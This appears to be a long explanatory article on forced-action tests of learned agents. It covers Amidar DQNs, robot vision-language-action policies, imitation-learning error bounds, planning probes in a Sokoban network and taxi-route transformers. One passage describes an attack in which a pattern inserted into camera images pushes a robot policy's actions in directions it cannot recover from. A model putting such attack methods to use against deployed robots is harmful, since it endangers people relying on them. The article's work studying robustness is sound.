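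In the running example, with α at 5%, the five squares on the agent's usual route are on-policy. The other 20 squares are off-policy, including the square in column 4 of the bottom row, which the agent enters about 3% of the time. With α at 1%, that square would be on-policy. A version of the maze with an extra wall would be unreachable, because no sequence of moves can add a wall.

Witty and colleagues say that an agent generalises to a set of states if, in those states, its estimate of future reward is close to the reward it goes on to earn, and that reward is close to the best possible. They call success on the three sets repetition, interpolation and extrapolation.

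This scheme classifies states, which is enough for a network that receives only the last few frames. But a recurrent network can be in an on-policy state with an unfamiliar history. If a tester forces the gridworld agent right and then left, the agent returns to its usual square, but its hidden state now reflects two moves that the agent never normally makes there.

### The Amidar experiments

The 2018 study tested deep Q-networks, which estimate the Q-value of every action and take the action with the highest estimate. The networks played a version of Amidar that the team had written so they could change its contents. In Amidar, the player earns points the first time it travels along each line segment of a grid and has to avoid five enemies.

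The team created off-policy states by letting each agent play for 100, 200 and so on up to 900 steps, then making it take 10 or 20 random actions. They also had agents take over partway through games played by people or by different trained agents. For the human starts, four people played 30 games each, and the team took positions from 75 of the longer action sequences.

The team created unreachable states by altering the game before play began. They removed one to four enemies, moved an enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, marked one to four segments as already filled, or started the player on a random tile.

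The agents overestimated their future reward in both the off-policy and the unreachable states. In ordinary play, their estimation errors were small and about equally likely to be positive or negative. Agents earned less reward in tests where they overestimated more.

The worst failures came from the filled segments and the random starting tiles. The agent often stood still until the game ended, sometimes without completing any segments. In one case, filling one segment cut the reward to about a tenth, even though it left the player slightly closer to finishing the level. Estimation errors were consistently larger and games were shorter on the altered boards than after random actions, human starts or agent swaps.

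These low scores could have meant that the altered games were harder, so the team trained a separate agent on each altered version to check. The agent trained with filled segments earned 77% of the baseline reward, and the one trained on random starting tiles earned 90%, so both versions were playable. The agent trained with missing enemies earned only 14%, even though removing enemies should make the game easier, so scores from that condition are hard to interpret.

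The team also measured how far the network's last-layer activations in the altered games lay from those on the training data. Agents did worst where the distance was greatest, including on the filled segments and random starting tiles. A large distance gives a tester some warning that a situation is unfamiliar to the network, but a small one doesn't rule out failure. As Witty and colleagues point out, a network could also fail by treating two importantly different states as the same. Researchers have also measured the shift that forced detours cause in a transformer trained on taxi routes.

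More varied training helped most. One agent began every training game with 50 random actions. It beat the baseline in every condition and earned almost twice as much reward from human starts and on all the altered boards. Shrinking some of the network's layers also helped. Training until the reward stopped rising made agents slightly worse in unfamiliar states than stopping early did.

The game probably made the agents fragile. Amidar always starts from the same position and has no randomness in its rules. An agent that always takes its top-scoring action therefore plays an identical game on every run, and it can rely on almost any feature of the screen in place of any other. These are the conditions for the policy confounding that Suau and colleagues later described.

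Researchers had already developed several ways to add variety to such games. Random starts, like the 50 opening actions, vary the agent's starting position. Sticky actions add variety throughout the game by replacing the agent's chosen action, with a fixed probability, with a repeat of its previous one. An agent trained this way regularly has its choices overridden, but only by a repeat of the action it has just taken, so a forced reversal of direction could still be new to it.

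### Robots pushed off course

The Amidar study covers one game and a type of network from the 2010s. Researchers have recently studied a similar question in vision-language-action models, much larger networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot arm movements. These models learn largely from recorded demonstrations, and most tests start the arm from a standard position.

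Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, tested whether such policies can finish a task after something goes wrong partway through. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, most of their test cases came from altered actions. For the first 150 steps only, the team added random noise to each movement the policy selected, up to the full normal action range in each of three directions. To test another policy, they replayed the recorded actions up to the point where the run had gone wrong, then gave that policy control.

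The table gives six policies' success rates from normal starting positions, on all 200 recovery cases, and on the 127 cases created with noise.

| Policy | Normal start | All recovery cases | Noise cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 85.2% | 37.8% | 32.6% |
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 64.4% | 65.0% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.7% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| UnifoLM | 98.8% | 48.0% | 43.6% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.8% | 52.1% | 48.0% |
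| Fast-WAM | 96.8% | 54.0% | 52.8% |

UnifoLM was the best policy from a normal start but only the fourth best at recovery, so a high score on the usual route predicted little about performance away from it.

The team discarded deviations that the policy later corrected without help. They also kept only cases in which four reference policies together succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts, which removed the easiest and hardest cases. The absolute recovery rates partly reflect this selection, so they do not measure how often noise makes these policies fail.

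Each tested policy also took control with an empty history, so the difficulty had to come from the positions of the arm and the objects rather than from memory of earlier actions. Nearly all of these positions were recoverable, since at least one of the six policies succeeded at least once in 199 of the 200 LIBERO cases. When π0.5 started 30 steps earlier in the recorded run, its success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0%.

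Li and colleagues also compared their results with published scores on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, layout or starting position before the task begins. Of the four policies compared, Fast-WAM scored lowest on LIBERO-Plus, at 51.5%, but second highest at recovery. Cosmos-Policy scored 82.2% on LIBERO-Plus and 52.1% at recovery. The comparison is rough because different teams ran the evaluations, but it suggests that coping with an altered scene and coping with the results of wrong actions are partly separate abilities. Witty and colleagues made a similar distinction between unreachable states and off-policy ones.

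The damage from wrong actions depends on which actions they are. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which a pattern inserted digitally into the camera images misleads a robot policy. They recorded how far the attack changed each action and, for comparison, applied random changes of the same size to an unattacked policy. After two seconds of random changes, the policy could still complete 62 of 69 tasks when the direction changed every 0.4 seconds, and 60 of 69 when it stayed the same. After two seconds of the attack, it could complete only 25. Since the sizes matched, the attack must have pushed the arm in directions that were particularly hard to recover from. A tester who forces random actions may therefore find an agent robust when a few well-chosen actions would make it fail.

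The same team found that restoring a saved simulation can itself change the policy's actions. The standard LIBERO snapshot omits the gripper's internal command, the camera image from the moment of saving, and some details of the scene. Without the gripper command, the first action after restoring could differ from the original by 0.148 on the normalised scale. Testers who branch forced and unforced runs from a saved state should first check that an unforced branch reproduces the original run exactly.

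A failing motor also makes a robot's movement differ from the one its policy selected. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm for a number of steps, released it, and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task. Locking the joint also took the arm to quite different states from those produced by random action noise. A version of π0.5 trained to resist disturbances did no better than the original when joints stayed locked, with average success rates of 47.5% and 48.4%. Training with one kind of override may therefore not prepare a network for another.

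### How small errors compound

These robot policies learned by imitation, and researchers have studied mathematically how imitation learning fails. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict an expert's action in each state the expert visited. A wrong prediction takes the policy to a state that the expert would not have been in. The training data may contain nothing similar, which makes another error more likely, and that error can take the policy even further from the states the expert visited.

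Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose the imitator errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps,

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\varepsilon$$

where *J* is the expected total cost, π̂ is the imitator and π* is the expert. One factor of *T* is there because the first error can come at any of *T* steps. The other is there because everything after that error may go wrong, at a cost of up to 1 per step.

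The bound cannot be improved in general. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence and uses each prediction as the input for the next. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The formula fits a sequence in which one slip makes every later prediction wrong until a second slip happens to correct them. The table applies it to an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

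| Steps | Mistakes if errors did not spread | Mistakes in the example | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |

Doubling the length of a task nearly quadruples the number of mistakes an imitator makes, because mistakes lead it into situations its training didn't cover, where it makes more. A forced action starts the same process when the tester chooses. An imitator that follows its usual route almost perfectly may fail after one forced step because its training included no examples of returning to that route.

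Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, collects the missing examples. It first trains a policy on the expert's runs. That policy then acts in the environment, and the expert labels every state the policy visits with the correct action, including states it reached through its own errors. The algorithm adds these labeled states to the existing data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats.

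The bound for the best policy that DAgger finds is

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^{*}) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the single policy that best fits the states the successive policies visited, averaged over those states. The O(1) term does not grow with *T*. The most that one wrong action can add to the total cost, if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, is *u*. In the gridworld, where each move costs 1, mistakenly stepping right in column 3 adds two moves, one out and one back, so *u* is about 2. Over 100 steps at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the part of the bound that grows with *T* is then 0.2 instead of 10. In Sokoban, where a wrong push may be permanent, *u* can be as large as the number of steps remaining, and DAgger's guarantee may be no better than the original one.

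In the racing game Super Tux Kart, behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps by a human driver. The laps were all similar and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of training, DAgger's driver never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its data contained no examples of what to do when standing right next to one. DAgger's player got stuck there in early rounds, received the right labels, and learned to get out.

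Later work has qualified the quadratic bound in both directions. Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning can do better when trained with the logarithmic loss, a common objective that penalises a network more heavily the less probability it gave the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state and the network applies one rule at every step, the shortfall for a given number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to *T*.

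Robot control can be worse, because the actions are continuous. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the task's length *T*, by a factor of $C^T$ for some *C* greater than 1. With *C* at 1.1, that factor is nearly 14,000 after 100 steps, although the total error has a ceiling. This is a worst case, and in many tasks the error grows more slowly.

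Zhang and colleagues prove that adding random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out can prevent this growth. The expert then has to correct small deviations, and these corrections are recorded too. In a simulated running task, enough noise improved the imitator about as much as more complicated methods in which the expert gives advice over several rounds. The noise in effect forces actions during data collection, which adds states just off the expert's route to the training distribution.

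They also study action chunking, in which a policy outputs several actions at once and carries them out without checking the result. Chunking can limit compounding errors when the robot's low-level controller is stable. But a policy that works in chunks of eight steps cannot respond to a movement forced in the middle of a chunk until that chunk ends, so a delay of a few steps doesn't mean it missed the change.

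### Learning from another agent's actions

Reinforcement learning agents usually generate their own training data, which protects them from some of these problems. Ostrovski and colleagues measured this protection in an experiment they call tandem learning. An active agent learns by playing an Atari game as usual. A passive agent with the same design but different starting weights learns from the same data in the same order, and plays only during evaluation.

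Across 57 games, the passive agents generally learned poorly from data that was good enough for their active partners. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent normally took, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, their top-scoring actions differed in an average of more than 75% of the states the active agent visited.

Ostrovski and colleagues trace the failure to actions that are rare in the data. If an active agent overestimates an action's value, it takes the action, gets less reward than expected, and corrects the estimate. A passive agent never takes the action, so the error can persist. Every update for a familiar action also changes weights that the network uses for unfamiliar ones, which can make its estimates for the unfamiliar actions worse.

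A stricter version of the experiment rules out different starting weights as the cause. The team trained an agent, copied it, then froze the original and trained the copy on data the original generated. Although the copy started out identical to the policy that produced its data, its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. When the team trained the copy only to predict the rewards that followed the original's actions, its predictions for those actions became accurate while its play collapsed.

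The passive agent's relative performance improved when the active agent took more random actions, but sticky actions made no substantial difference. With sticky actions, the game overrides the agent's choice, but the data still records the action the agent selected, so it contains no new choices to learn from. Letting the passive agent contribute some of the data helped much more. Ostrovski and colleagues report that the gap between the two agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the data came from the passive agent's own play, and disappeared at 50%.

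*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), a follow-up study of groups of agents that share their data, distinguishes the data's coverage from how off-policy it is. Coverage describes which states and actions the data contains. How off-policy the data is also depends on the agent learning from it, because the same data can contain actions that one agent's policy would often choose but another's rarely would.

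A tester therefore has to consider which actions the network was trained on, as well as which states. A network may have processed a state millions of times and still have unreliable value estimates for most of the actions available there. After a forced action, the agent chooses its next move by comparing all of those estimates, so a single overestimate can lead it to choose the wrong action. The risk is greatest for networks trained entirely on another agent's recordings, because they could never try an overestimated action and correct the estimate.

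## What do forced pauses show about planning in a Sokoban agent?

Researchers have used forced pauses to investigate whether a network that plays Sokoban plans its moves. A pause gives the network more time to compute without changing the puzzle, whereas the forced actions in the Atari and robot experiments put the agent in unfamiliar surroundings. If the agent plays better after a pause, the cause must be a change in its hidden state during the pause.

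### The game and the network

To solve a Sokoban puzzle, the agent has to push every box onto a target. It cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The puzzles in these experiments mostly come from Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated levels, each with four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

In the version Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for every step. Pushing the nearest box onto a target earns a point early, but it may block another box's route and prevent the agent from earning the 10 points. An agent that works out its later pushes before making the first one can avoid this.

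*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the network that most of this work studies, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM called DRC(3,3). Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with a set of activations for every square, and each update combines a square's activations with those of its neighbours. The first 3 is the number of layers, and the second is the number of times the network runs through them before each move. Each run is called a tick, so three ticks make nine layer updates. The network is called "model-free" because its designers gave it no model of the game's rules and no search procedure, and trained it from reward alone.

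The agent sees the whole board at every step, so its hidden state is mainly useful for keeping the results of earlier computation. In the small gridworld, the hidden state had to record facts that the observation left out. During each thinking step, the testers discard the network's move, so the network gets three more ticks of computation but no new information.

### The first pause experiment

Researchers usually say an agent plans if it uses an explicit model of its world to predict the results of its actions. Guez and colleagues proposed judging planning by behaviour instead. They expected a planning agent to generalise to new puzzles, learn from relatively little data, and do better when given more time.

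To test the third property, Guez and colleagues overrode up to 10 actions at the start of each level in trained networks with ones that had no effect. Five DRC networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, improved by about 5%. A fully connected LSTM, a simpler recurrent network whose memory is not laid out like the board, did not improve. The researchers concluded that the DRC networks had learned a strategy that they compute and refine through a series of identical steps, as a planning algorithm does.

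The LSTM result shows that extra steps do not help every recurrent network. But the LSTM was a much weaker player, with its best version solving 74% of ordinary levels compared with 99% for DRC(3,3), so the two networks differed in more than their ability to use a pause. The team also built the medium set of test levels from puzzles that a small DRC network had failed ten times with its memory wiped at every step. Carrying a computation from one step to the next is likely to help on such puzzles, so the 5% is not an estimate of how much pauses help in general.

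The experiment also does not show what the network does during the pause. Bush and colleagues point out that an agent can behave as if it were planning while using some other mechanism that happens to work in the same environment.

### How much pauses help, and on which levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 2 billion steps and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and that the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. The 4.7% is most likely in percentage points, since elsewhere the paper measures the effect of thinking by subtracting one success rate from another. The network solved 76.6% of these levels without thinking steps, so with six it would have solved about 81.3%, including about a fifth of the levels it had previously failed. If the 4.7% were a relative increase, the new rate would be 80.2%.

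The number of pauses used to get the figure is less clear. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a 2025 follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, also gives 4.7%, but for a network that receives the first observation ten times.

Much of the gain came from avoiding hasty pushes. On the levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it had no pauses. In one of these levels, it blocked the second box's route while pushing the first, but with pauses it placed the first box so that the others had room. The 4.7% is a net figure, though, and pauses do not improve every game. In another level, they led the agent to take a longer route.

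The levels that DRC(3,3) solved only after longer pauses tended to have longer optimal solutions, as one would expect if the network used the pauses to work on the puzzle. The gain could also have an explanation that doesn't involve planning. The hidden state contains nothing about the board when a level begins, so a few extra steps may simply bring the network into its normal working condition. But in that case, a short pause should be enough for any level.

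The evidence is weaker for DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer that runs once per step. Pauses helped it too, but the levels it solved after longer pauses did not have longer solutions.

### The plan inside the network

To find out what happens during a pause, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state. The most useful probe predicts, for each square, which way the agent will next push a box off it, if at all. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted pushes that occur with the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts, was 86.4%. The probe also identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

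Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the activations so that the probe would predict a different direction for a box. The box moved in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. They noticed that the edits tended to fail when the new direction would have trapped the box, so they also calculated a best-case success rate. In 82.5% of steps, an edit towards at least one of the three alternative directions worked.

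The best-case figure of 82.5% does not show that avoiding traps explains the failures. If each edit had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one of three edits would work 87% of the time. The 49.3% average is still good evidence that the network uses this information, especially compared with the result for a probe of the agent's own direction of movement. That probe had an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time.

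During the thinking steps, the plan decoded by the box probe becomes longer and predicts the agent's later pushes more accurately. Bush and colleagues found the same with a separately trained DRC(3,3). They held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels and applied their probes after each of the 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose, both for predicting which way the agent would push boxes and for predicting the direction from which it would enter each square.

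These scores compare the plan with the moves the agent later made. A rising score therefore means that the plan matches those moves more closely, but the moves may not be good ones. The higher success rate is the evidence that the later plans are also better.

A low initial score could also be partly due to the probe's training data. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each level because the plan was still forming. When they applied the probe during pauses at the start of a level, they were using it on activations from a stage it had not been trained on.

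In the follow-up on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the plan without a trained probe. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state, each of which has one activation per square of the board, and found that many stand for movement in one direction. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible in these channels at the first step. Over the following ticks, each route grew forward from the box and backward from the target.

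The network depends on keeping this information between steps. When the team erased what the 59 path channels carried over from earlier computation, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The path channels also suggest why a pause would help. The network extends a route by only a few squares per tick, so it needs many ticks to connect a box to a distant target. An agent that has to move after three ticks may act before the route is complete.

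To see when this ability appears in training, Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when forced to stay still for five steps. The two measures were strongly correlated, but a network improves in many ways as it trains, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other. Their edits to the plan are better evidence of a causal link. In levels with a short and a long route, the edits made the agent take the longer route itself in up to 98.8% of cases and push a box the longer way in up to 80.6%.

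### Pacing in circles

The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. They proposed that training had reinforced this behaviour because it gives the network time to compute before it makes an irreversible push.

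If that is right, cycles should start when the plan is poor, and the plan should improve quickly during them. The team compared steps in cycles on hard levels with steps outside cycles at the same point in other games.

| Measure from the box probe | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Average gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

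Both predictions hold, but some of the faster improvement in the second comparison may have nothing to do with pacing, because a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%.

Forced pauses test more directly whether the agent paces to gain time. If it does, it should pace less when the tester gives it that time. Making the agent pause for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the cycles that would otherwise have occurred in the first five steps. For DRC(1,1), pausing removed more than 60%.

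The comparison in the table counts against the explanation that the network paces early in every level, whatever the state of its plan. Such a network could produce the same result, because the forced pauses would use up the early period. But the comparison matches steps by their position in the level, and the plans at the start of cycles were still much worse than the others.

The team also replaced individual cycles. When the agent was about to walk a cycle, they gave it the same number of thinking steps instead and compared the rest of the game with the original. In at least 60% of levels, the agent followed the same path for at least 30 steps. That often covers a whole game, since half of the ordinary training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer.

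In those games, standing still apparently worked as well as walking. The match does not prove that the network formed the same plan in both cases, since some levels have only one sensible solution. Pausing the agent for fewer steps than the cycle would have taken would be a useful further control. If the network needs the time, more cycles should remain after shorter pauses.

### Could the cycles be a side effect?

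All these results also fit the explanation that pacing is a side effect of changes to the plan. When the network's plan changes, its preferred direction may change too, and the agent may turn back. In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent take three steps to the right, return to its starting point and go left. Cycles that arose this way would start when the plan was poor, coincide with rapid changes to it, and disappear if a pause let the plan settle first. Pacing would still give the agent more time to plan, but training need not have favoured it for that reason.

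To distinguish the two explanations, the team trained new networks for 800 million steps with a fifth action, "do nothing". The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, and the penalty for doing nothing was between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the network. The networks should replace their cycles with pauses if training favours waiting while the plan is poor, but they would have little reason to use the new action if cycles were only a side effect of changing plans.

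The networks did replace many of their circles with pauses, and replaced more when the penalty for pausing was smaller. The total number of steps they spent in cycles, counting pauses, stayed roughly the same or fell slightly. If the networks had paused only because the penalty was small, this total should have risen as the penalty shrank. Since it did not, the result suggests that they needed a certain amount of time and took it in the way that was penalized least. The paper attributes the remaining circles to a small share of accidental cycles.

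The comparison between these networks is limited because they may have differed in more than how they waited. Their success rates ranged from about 60% to 70%. The paper describes these rates as similar, but a 10-point difference is about twice the benefit of six thinking steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing "purposeful", which is reasonable if it means that training favoured it. They found little sign that the original network represents that it is pacing. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes.

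### Was a pause foreign to the network?

The original DRC(3,3) had no action for pausing, so a thinking step might have taken it outside its training distribution. But the rules of Sokoban imply that it had received repeated frames before, because walking into a wall leaves the image unchanged. The network receives no record of its previous action, so when the agent stands next to a wall, a thinking step gives the network exactly the same input as a failed move into that wall.

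Such repeats must have been common early in training, when the agent's moves were close to random. An agent choosing uniformly among four moves next to a single wall would repeat a frame one time in four, and six times in a row about once in 4,096 attempts. In a corner, the chance of six repeats is 1 in 64. As the agent improved, it had less reason to walk into walls, because each failed move lowered its score by 0.1 points. Long runs of identical frames were therefore probably rare by the end of training. When the agent has no wall or blocked box beside it, every move changes the board, so training could not have produced a repeated frame there.

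A short pause is therefore only mildly unusual for this network, while a long one is much more unusual. The slight drop in success beyond 16 thinking steps may reflect this difference. Taufeeque and colleagues also adapted the network to larger puzzles by replacing its output stage, and long pauses had erratic effects on these puzzles. The agent solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. It solved another only with 128 thinking steps, a pause longer than any game it had played in training. On most sets of larger puzzles, two to four thinking steps helped somewhat, and adding more brought no further benefit.

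Distribution shift is a better explanation for these failures than for the gains. An unfamiliar input could occasionally improve the agent's play by accident, for instance by disrupting a bad first move, but it would be unlikely to also lengthen the plan, help most on levels with long solutions, and remove the agent's habit of pacing. The networks trained with a "do nothing" action provide evidence without this problem, because they chose their own pauses and had done so throughout training. They show that extra time is worth taking in this game, although they don't directly show how the original network responds to a forced pause.

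Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no memory and processes each image from scratch, so pausing it has no effect. A probe could still read a plan from its activations with an F1 score of 84.5%, almost as high as for DRC(3,3), but the plan did not improve over successive steps. An agent that gains nothing from pauses may therefore still have a plan.

### A plan, or a search among plans?

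Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish between having a plan and searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A search generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. They were confident that DRC(3,3) has a plan and improves it with time, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search.

Their first reason was that they could not find activations that gave the value of each competing plan. Their second was that the number of thinking steps the network needed for a level did not correlate with the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm, on the same level. Neither reason is strong. The value of a plan may be stored in a form that their probes could not read, and different levels would be hard for a network that searches differently from A*. They acknowledge that the network may search using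 another rule of thumb.

Bush and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their examples, the agent's plan first contained an obvious but blocked route, then changed to a longer one that worked. The plan also grew from several boxes and targets at once. They describe this as a parallel search that runs forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Their evidence for parallel search is a selection of examples, and a network that repeatedly repairs a single plan might look much the same.

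The path-channel study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network can hold two routes for the same box at once. Connections between the channels make each direction suppress the others, so the stronger route soon eliminates the weaker. When the team cut these connections, both routes remained active. They also found a form of backtracking. In one large level, the network extended a route until it hit a wall. The wall produced negative activations that spread back along the route and weakened it, and another route then took over. When the team forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

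The network thus generates alternatives and selects among them, as the earlier definition of search requires. Whether it also evaluates their predicted outcomes is less clear. Obstacles and targets affect the strength of a route's activations, which the paper compares to an estimate of value, but this strength does not reflect the extra steps a longer route takes. The network usually selects the shorter of two routes because that route connects the box to its target sooner and suppresses the other route. The team could exploit this to make the agent take the longer one. It is therefore reasonable to say that the network does not search if search requires comparing expected rewards, or that it does if any competition that eliminates unworkable routes is enough.

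Forced pauses cannot show which of these views is right, because extending a single route and comparing several both take time. But they can show when a failure is not due to a lack of time. Taufeeque and colleagues built zigzag levels in which the agent has to push boxes along a winding corridor. The adapted network solved them up to 15 by 15 squares and failed at 16 by 16, however many thinking steps it received. In the later study, the team strengthened the connections that extend a route by a factor of 1.2, and the network solved the 16-by-16 level and similar ones up to 25 by 25. The network had needed a stronger signal to hold a long route together, and extra thinking steps did not supply it.

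## Do forced detours show that a navigation model lacks a map?

A forced detour puts a navigation model on a street it did not choose, unlike a forced pause in Sokoban, which leaves the board unchanged. The model then has to give directions from that street. An accurate map would let it continue from any intersection, so a failure after a detour looks like evidence that it lacks one. Two research teams studied the same navigation model and drew opposite conclusions from its failures.

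In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, forced them to take detours, and concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the model that had performed best under detours. They found a faithful map inside it and attributed its failures to the network failing to track its position.

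### Three kinds of taxi route

Vafa and colleagues started with records of New York taxi trips in early 2014 and a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street leaves its intersection in one of eight compass directions. A training sequence gives the origin and destination, lists the moves between them ("N", "SW" and so on), and ends with an end marker. The transformers learned to predict each item from the ones before it and never received the map.

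The team built three sets of routes and trained a model on each:

- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million routes, each the shortest path between the two ends of a real trip.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million routes, computed after adding random delays to the streets, as traffic might.
- **Random walks:** 91 million routes that start at a random intersection, take random exits, and treat wherever they stop as the destination.

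All three models passed the usual checks. The move they ranked highest was legal almost 100% of the time. A linear probe correctly identified the taxi's current intersection from the activations in 91% of cases for the shortest-path model, 92% for the noisy model and 99% for the random-walk model. When the shortest-path model generated routes between new pairs of intersections, 97% of them were the true shortest path.

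### What the detours did

At each step of the detour test, the model proposed a move, and with a fixed probability the testers replaced it with another legal move. The replacement was chosen at random in random detours and was the model's lowest-ranked legal move in adversarial detours. The testers made sure the destination could still be reached. They also replaced the proposed move with the forced one in the model's input, so the model had a correct record of where the taxi had gone.

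The table gives the fraction of routes that were valid at each detour rate.

| Detours | Model | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
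| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

A single detour seems to have been enough to make the shortest-path model fail. Its held-out routes averaged about 39 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, at most 1 − 0.99³⁹, or 32%, of routes of that length would include any detour. The model failed on 31% of routes when detours were random and 34% when they were adversarial. The standard errors are about 5 percentage points, so the match is rough, but it suggests that the model rarely recovered from a detour.

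This model was so fragile because it had been trained only on shortest paths, and a route that includes a forced move is usually no longer a shortest path. The imitation-trained drivers had the same problem, since their human demonstrations contained few recoveries.

The random-walk model was much more robust than the two shortest-path models. It completed nearly every route at a 10% detour rate, which forces about five moves in a 50-move route. When the testers replaced half of its moves at random, it still produced valid routes 97% of the time. MIT's November 2024 news article, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, states that the detours caused all the navigation models to fail, which is a fair description of only the shortest-path models.

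### The compression metric

Vafa and colleagues used detours but also wanted a stricter test than checking the next move, because a model can pass that check even if it has learned almost nothing. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, in which players drop disks until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, and keeps no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

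Their alternative uses the fact that different routes can lead to the same place. A taxi that goes north and then east may arrive at the same corner as one that goes east and then north. If both are headed for the same destination, the same continuations are legal for both, so a model that tracks the taxi's position should accept the same continuations after either route.

The compression metric tests this in four steps:

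1. Pick an intersection and a destination, and find two routes of equal length that arrive at the intersection.
2. Have the model generate 30 complete continuations after one route.
3. Give the model the other route, and check whether it assigns a probability above 0.01 to every item in those continuations.
4. Count the pair as a pass only if every item clears the threshold.

The score is the average pass rate. The shortest-path model scored 0.10, the noisy one 0.05 and the random-walk one 0.50.

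The fourth step makes the metric very strict. Thirty continuations of 80 moves contain 2,400 moves, and one bad move fails the pair. If errors were independent, an error rate of about one in 3,500 moves would fail half of all pairs. A model could therefore score 0.50 even if it treats the two routes alike almost everywhere.

The compression score also depends on the threshold. In a smaller set of runs, the random-walk model scored 0.16 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.46 with 0.01, and 0.79 with 0.0001. But a very low threshold would let a model score well by accepting almost anything. A companion metric guards against this by testing whether the model can tell two places apart. It takes the continuations that are legal from one place but not the other and measures the share that the model correctly separates. The random-walk model still separated 97% of them at a threshold of 0.0001, but only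 11% at 0.000001, where its compression score rose to 0.99.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold. The evidence is strong for the two shortest-path models, which did badly on at least one metric throughout. The random-walk model came much closer to passing both metrics at a threshold of 0.0001, although its compression score of 0.79 was still well short of the perfect score the true map would get.

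### Drawing the map from the routes

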